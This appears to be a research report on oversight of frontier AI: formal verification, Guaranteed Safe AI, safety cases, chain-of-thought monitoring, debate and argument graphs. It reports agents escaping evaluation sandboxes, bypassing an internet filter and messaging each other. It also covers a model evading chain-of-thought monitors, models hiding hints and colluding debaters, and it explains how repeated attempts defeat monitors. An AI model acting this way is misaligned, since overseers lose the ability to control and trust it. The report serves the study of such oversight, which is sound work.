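SAIL's *Secure AI Assistants* describes a project with King's College London on AI assistants in phones, homes, workplaces and healthcare. The project aims to specify, verify and monitor the assistants' security behaviour using explicit models, the approach on which the shared doctoral centre was founded. It treats an assistant as a system of several AI models, with users and attackers, so the work is closer to verifying the surrounding software than to verifying a network. King's leads the project, which has £1.5 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, and names Microsoft among the partners. The project page describes aims but reports no results. It also says that most users do not know how to protect themselves, which proofs about software would not solve.

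The lab's recent papers are mostly about systems other than frontier models. Lomuscio's 2025 and 2026 papers on the doctoral centre's list (UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, *Publications*) are about image changes such as blurring, faster bound propagation, ensembles of decision trees and the detection of unusual inputs. None of the titles mentions language models. SAIL's own list does include *Validating, Not Sampling*, a 2026 paper by Aron, Brix and colleagues on vision-language models and the vision-language-action models that control robots. Its title suggests results about whole regions of inputs instead of samples. A NeurIPS 2026 paper by Hekal and colleagues verifies systems that combine neural networks with automata.

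The lab therefore seems to be approaching large models more through robots than through chatbots. That makes sense given the specification problem. A vision-language-action model outputs a movement, and an engineer can state limits on a gripper's speed or position much more easily than limits on the content of a conversation.

Other researchers in the department test agents without trying to prove anything about them. Sergio Maffeis's group tried three attacks and eight defences on four open-source language models that can call software functions, according to Ntumba's summary in *Papers from the Department of Computing accepted at AAAI 2026*. The group found that the models were not safe by default and that the defences were not ready for real use. Such tests can reveal weaknesses that no specification covers, but a defence that stopped all three attacks might still fail against a fourth.

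### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

The most ambitious case for proofs comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that tests cannot give enough assurance about highly capable and autonomous systems, because nobody can test every dangerous situation in advance. They propose three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
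- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification in the world model

For an AI system $\pi$, a world model $M$ and a specification $\varphi$, the aim is a guarantee such as

$$\Pr_M(\varphi \mid \pi) \ge 1 - \delta$$

with a very small $\delta$. The structure is the same as in the lab's neural agent-environment systems, where the transition function is the world model. The difference is in scope, since Dalrymple and colleagues want world models that cover whatever a powerful AI system might affect. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the approach, with Dalrymple as its director. In its original design, a "gatekeeper" would let an AI system act in a particular field, such as balancing an electricity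 grid, only if it could prove that the action was safe enough.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), considers the world model the weak part. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it correctly. For the threats that worry people most, such as an engineered virus, nobody has a model of the human body precise enough to prove what a new molecule would do, and nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail. He doesn't expect AI to remove these obstacles soon.

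A simple inequality shows how much depends on this:

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \le \Pr_M(\text{harm}) + \Pr(M \text{ is wrong in a way that matters})$$

If a proof limits the probability of harm to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model the proof relies on is badly wrong, the overall limit is just over 1%, and a stronger proof would barely lower it.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee holds only relative to the world model. One reply to Dickson is that the model does not have to be exact if it allows for more than can really happen. Take the robot that halves its remaining distance to the 1-metre mark at every step. If its wheels may slip, so that it moves $c$ times as far as the network intends, its new distance $x'$ satisfies

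$$x' - 1 = (x - 1)(1 - 0.5c)$$

This is never negative as long as $c$ is at most 2. The proof therefore holds even if the robot sometimes moves twice as far as it should, and the engineer doesn't need an exact theory of friction. The proof fails if someone pushes the wall, because a cautious model only protects against the kinds of error that somebody thought to include.

Another reply is to use many world models instead of one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm From an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Matt MacDermott, proposes judging each action by the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible given the evidence. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and put the risk of harm at 1%, 10% and 90%. The weighted average risk is 7.7%. If the system must consider every theory with a probability of at least 10%, it assumes a risk of 10%.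 If it must also consider the third theory, it assumes 90% and would probably refuse to act. The result depends on the probability threshold, and the guarantee fails if none of the theories is close to the truth.

These replies are convincing for an electricity grid, where engineers already trust their models, but much weaker for a general assistant, whose world model would have to predict what people do with its answers. The dispute therefore depends partly on which systems one has in mind.

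### Which parts of a safety case a proof could support

Proofs can be useful to a developer even if they don't show that a whole system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies this idea to the training of frontier models, where agents may act before anyone has decided to release them.

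Events in 2026 showed why that matters. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents in cybersecurity evaluations had broken into outside organisations' systems, and Anthropic's evaluations had been misconfigured. METR, which evaluates frontier models, investigated the OpenAI case and found that agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages. OpenAI later reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed a filter on its internet access.

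Some of these failures concern properties that formal methods have long dealt with. "No connection from this evaluation reaches an address outside the list" is a precise statement about a network's settings, and a program can check it before the evaluation starts. Isolation between agents is a matter of what each can learn about the others, which is what epistemic logic describes. The table divides a possible safety case for a training run into claims:

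| Claim | What a proof could show | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can reach only approved systems | The network rules and permission code block every other route in the design | The design includes every real route, and the hardware works as described |
| Agents cannot communicate with each other | No agent's inputs depend on another's actions | There are no hidden channels, such as delays in shared machines |
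| A monitor catches harmful actions | Every action passes through the monitor before it takes effect | The monitor recognises harmful actions |
| The model does not try to cause harm | Very little at present | Tests of behaviour and studies of the model's internals |
| People can stop the run | The system halts within a fixed time after an order | Someone notices the problem and gives the order |

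A capable agent may search for routes that the designers forgot, and proving that a filter follows its rules does not help if those rules leave another route open. The specification for a training run therefore has to account for an agent that looks for gaps in it, which the specifications for runways and pendulums did not have to do.

Proofs, where they are possible, are also useful because agents can keep trying. If a monitor misses 5% of harmful actions, and the misses are independent, an agent that makes 14 attempts has a better than even chance of getting one through. With hundreds of agents, a miss is almost certain. A permission rule that blocks an action every time works equally well however many attempts are made.

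## What argumentation can offer the oversight of frontier models

A proof can show that every action of an AI agent passes through a monitor, but not that the monitor will recognise a harmful one. Recognising harm is hardest when the agent knows more than whoever is checking it. Scalable oversight is the study of ways to judge work too complex for people to judge directly. One approach is to read what a model writes while it thinks, and another is to have two models argue in front of a weaker judge. Argument graphs resemble both approaches in some ways.

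### Reading the chain of thought

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, a text in which it works through a problem before it answers. A person or a second model can read this text for warning signs, such as a plan to cheat on a test. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this might work because more of the relevant computation happens in ordinary language when a model writes out its reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum calls such monitoring a significant but fragile opportunity for oversight, which technical and commercial pressures could eliminate.

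A common test of faithfulness is to plant a hint in the question. Suppose a model answers A to a multiple-choice question, but switches to C when the question mentions that a professor favours C. If the chain of thought never mentions the professor, it omits something that changed the answer. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models often omit such hints. Mehta's *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2025), which covers over 9,000 similar test cases, also reports that models systematically leave hints out. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises another test, in which Lanham and colleagues altered the chain of thought by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. If the answer stays the same after half the reasoning is removed, the model probably didn't depend on that half.

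*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that chains of thought can mislead and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) replies that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An accurate account can be incomplete, and no short text could list everything that happens inside a large network. This is a reasonable defence of the chain as an explanation, but it helps a monitor less, because a monitor can't flag a motive that the chain leaves out. Meek and colleagues, also cited in *Lie to Me*, therefore treat monitorability as separate from faithfulness, and find that it varies sharply between model families.

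Monitorability can also fall from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests, that it saw no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

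The design of future models may make them even harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work without writing any of it down. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

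Dejl and colleagues cite evidence that chains of thought can be unfaithful as a reason to use argument graphs, which are faithful by construction because the verdict is computed from them. But a monitor reads a chain of thought to find out what a model is trying to do, whereas the graph in an ArgLLM gives reasons for and against a claim. A model that planned to sabotage a project wouldn't need to mention the plan in those reasons, so the graph can't replace the chain of thought as evidence of the model's intentions.

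Argumentation might be more useful inside the monitor. A separate model could write arguments from the agent's logs about the claim "this action breaks the rules", and a gradual semantics could compute the verdict. An engineer could then see why an alarm had gone off and correct a bad argument. The monitor would still miss anything that the logs and the chain of thought did not reveal.

### Debate before a weaker judge

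In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a method of oversight. Two models, which may be copies of one another, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which gave more true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser, which encourages each model to expose the other's errors. The method assumes that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

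Suppose debater A claims that the 1,024 payments in a ledger add up to £500,000, and debater B denies it. The judge has no time to add them all up. Instead, A states a total for each half of the ledger, and the judge checks that the two totals add up to £500,000. B then picks the half whose total it says is wrong, and A splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds, the judge has done ten additions and only has to look up the one remaining payment and compare it with A's figure. If A's original total was false, at least one half must have a false total, so B can keep picking a false total in each round until the look-up exposes the error. If all A's totals are true, the last figure will match the ledger whichever halves B picks.

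The theoretical case generalises this example. With advice from a single model, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle questions of the form

$$\exists x \; \varphi(x)$$

because the model supplies $x$ and the judge checks $\varphi$. These are the problems in NP, such as finding values that satisfy a logic puzzle. With two opposing debaters, the same judge can settle questions of the form

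$$\exists x_1 \, \forall x_2 \, \exists x_3 \cdots \varphi(x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots)$$

One debater chooses $x_1$, the other replies with $x_2$, and so on, and the judge again makes only one check at the end. If the statement is true, the first debater can win whatever the second replies, and if it is false, the second can win. Statements like this can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, which most researchers believe is much larger than NP.

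The result assumes that the debaters play perfectly, which may take an impractical amount of computation, and that the judge makes no mistake in the final check. Neither assumption is safe in practice. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (about 2025) describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater can quickly build an argument so tangled that an honest one would need exponential time to refute it. In the ledger example, B would know that the total is wrong but have no feasible way to tell which half contains the error. The institute is optimistic about solutions, though they may depend on strict assumptions, and it wants protocols that tolerate systematic human error. It says that researchers must solve these problems before such protocols can be used in practice.

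Experiments with debate have given mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two language models argue over the answers to questions about a story that the judge had not read. Human judges got 88% of the questions right after a debate and 60% without one. Weaker language models acting as judges got 76% right after a debate and 48% without one.

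These judges lacked information, and a debate is an obvious way to get it to them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Debate did better than having a single model argue for an answer that might be wrong. But compared with a judge answering alone, it clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Results varied by task when the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable, which is closer to the situation of someone overseeing a frontier model. The AI Security Institute's agenda still lists whether debate measurably improves performance as an open question.

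### What happens when the decisive objection is missing

The three mechanisms divide the work differently:

| | Chain-of-thought monitoring | Debate | ArgLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the arguments | The model under oversight | Two models with opposing incentives | Usually one model, for both sides |
| Who scores them | A person or model acting as monitor | The judge | Usually the same model |
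| What decides | The monitor, by raising an alarm or not | The judge's verdict | A fixed formula |
| What is guaranteed | Nothing about completeness | The honest side can win, given perfect play and a reliable judge | Anyone can recompute the verdict, and a change to an argument never moves it the wrong way |

An ArgLLM's formula gives the same verdict for the same graph every time, which no human judge can promise. But the guarantee begins only once the graph exists. Suppose a company asks an ArgLLM whether a software update is safe to install. The model writes the supporting argument "it passed all the tests", with a score of 0.8, and the attacking argument "its author was in a hurry", with a score of 0.3. From a neutral start, the DF-QuAD rule gives the claim a strength of

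$$0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.8 - 0.3) = 0.75$$

and the verdict is "safe". The model has left out the fact that the update sends customer data to an outside server. With that objection in the graph at a strength of 0.95, the combined attack would be $1 - 0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.965$, the claim would fall to 0.42 and the verdict would be "unsafe".

Recalculating the score doesn't reveal the omission, because 0.75 is the correct result for the graph as it stands. Removing each argument in turn doesn't reveal it either, since that only measures the effect of arguments already in the graph. Even if the model included the objection, it would have to score it above about 0.71 to reverse the verdict. At 0.5, the update would still be approved. The omission could be a mistake, or the model could have left the objection out to get an update it had written installed.

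Debate handles this problem better because the opposing model gains by raising the objection. This works only if the opponent has information about the server and is really trying to win. A copy of the same model might have the same blind spot, or might cooperate with its opponent against the judge. The AI Security Institute's agenda includes research on collusion between AI systems because such collusion could defeat automated monitoring.

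A debate can also examine a claim in more depth because it follows only one line of disagreement. In the ledger example, it takes ten rounds, while a graph that included both halves at every split would need 2,047 arguments to reach the same depth. ArgLLMs have so far used one or two layers, so the language model has to score arguments whose truth may depend on many further unstated steps.

A combined system could keep the DF-QuAD formula and add the incentives of debate. One model would defend the claim, a rival would earn a reward for finding objections, and a third would score the arguments without knowing who wrote them. However, models trained to win under DF-QuAD would probably learn to exploit the formula, for example by repeating one point in several wordings. Researchers could test whether a rival helps by planting known flaws in software and comparing how often the graph contains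 the relevant objection when one model writes both sides and when a rival writes the objections.

### People as judges and contesters

If the model misses an objection, a person may still add it. This safeguard works only if people can judge arguments written by a system that may argue better than they do. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than human experts, including champion debaters.

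This result threatens all three mechanisms wherever a person does the judging. Even where a formula calculates the outcome, a persuasive argument can sway the person who sets its inputs. Someone reviewing the software update might read a fluent explanation of why the outside server is harmless and lower the objection's score from 0.95 to 0.5. DF-QuAD would respond to the new score as promised, and the update would be approved.

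Persuasion may do less harm when both sides are good at it. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. The judges could also see which quotations from the story were genuine, so the debaters could not distort some of the facts. The source links that Vasileiou and colleagues propose for argument graphs would be a similar check. They would stop a model from inventing test results, but it could still leave out inconvenient ones.

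Vasileiou and colleagues argue more broadly for argumentative human-AI decision-making, in which people and AI systems build the graph together. The AI system gathers evidence and connects it to claims on a scale that no person could manage. The person sets the goals, judges which risks are acceptable and contributes knowledge of the case. A doctor, for example, might answer a warning about a drug interaction by pointing to the patient's genetic profile. In peer review, a graph could connect a paper's conclusions to its evidence, so a reviewer could challenge one weak step instead of the whole paper.

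They contrast this with most explainable AI, which explains a model's decisions after they are made. They also accept that current prototypes are far from the goal. ArgLLMs usually produce their arguments in a single pass instead of refining them through discussion, and nobody has established whether a person and an argumentative system make fewer mistakes together than either would alone. Language models also tend to do worse when they prepare an argument in several successive stages, because errors carry over from one stage to the next.

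Their case is strongest when the person knows something that the system doesn't, as the doctor does. The situation is often reversed in the oversight of a frontier model, which may understand the software update better than anyone who reviews it. Vasileiou and colleagues also suggest using people's corrections as feedback to align the system with professional standards. This risks rewarding the system for persuasive arguments as well as correct ones, since people may leave either unchallenged.

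### Uptake by funders and developers

Organisations working on frontier safety have shown little public sign of adopting computational argumentation. The AI Security Institute's agenda includes a plan for a safety case based on debate, but it doesn't mention argument graphs or gradual semantics. The institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 projects that received grants of up to £200,000 each, and none has argumentation in its title. Imperial's project is about confidential and certified AI inference.

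The AI Security Institute's largest relevant programme is the Alignment Project, which it runs with other governments, charities and companies. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces 60 grants from a £27 million fund and describes three of them. None of the three is about computational argumentation, but some of the other 57 might be. The closest of the three is Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

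Argumentation researchers may not get another chance to apply soon. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published in February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology promised a second round that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute said in *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

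OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services support alignment research in general through the Alignment Project, with £5.6 million coming from OpenAI. In its overview of Astra, OpenAI calls for audits that go beyond the chain of thought, but does not propose argumentation as one of them. Individual researchers at these companies may still cite the argumentation work.

Public money for argumentation in AI safety has come through a different route, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. APSS Lab's *NeSyDebates* describes a project led by Toni with about £1.6 million from the council, more than the £1 million maximum for an Alignment Project grant. It was one of four projects chosen from 85 proposals in a joint call with Japan's science and technology agency. Soteris Demetriou, a co-investigator, gives its dates as January 2026 to March 2031 on his own page.

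The project aims to turn policies, regulations and laws into arguments that a program can apply to new cases to detect, explain and prevent violations by generative AI. An argument graph would act as a safeguard on another model's output, and people could challenge its reasons. The planned tests, which involve legal documents and image generators, would not show whether the safeguard works against an agent trying to get around it.
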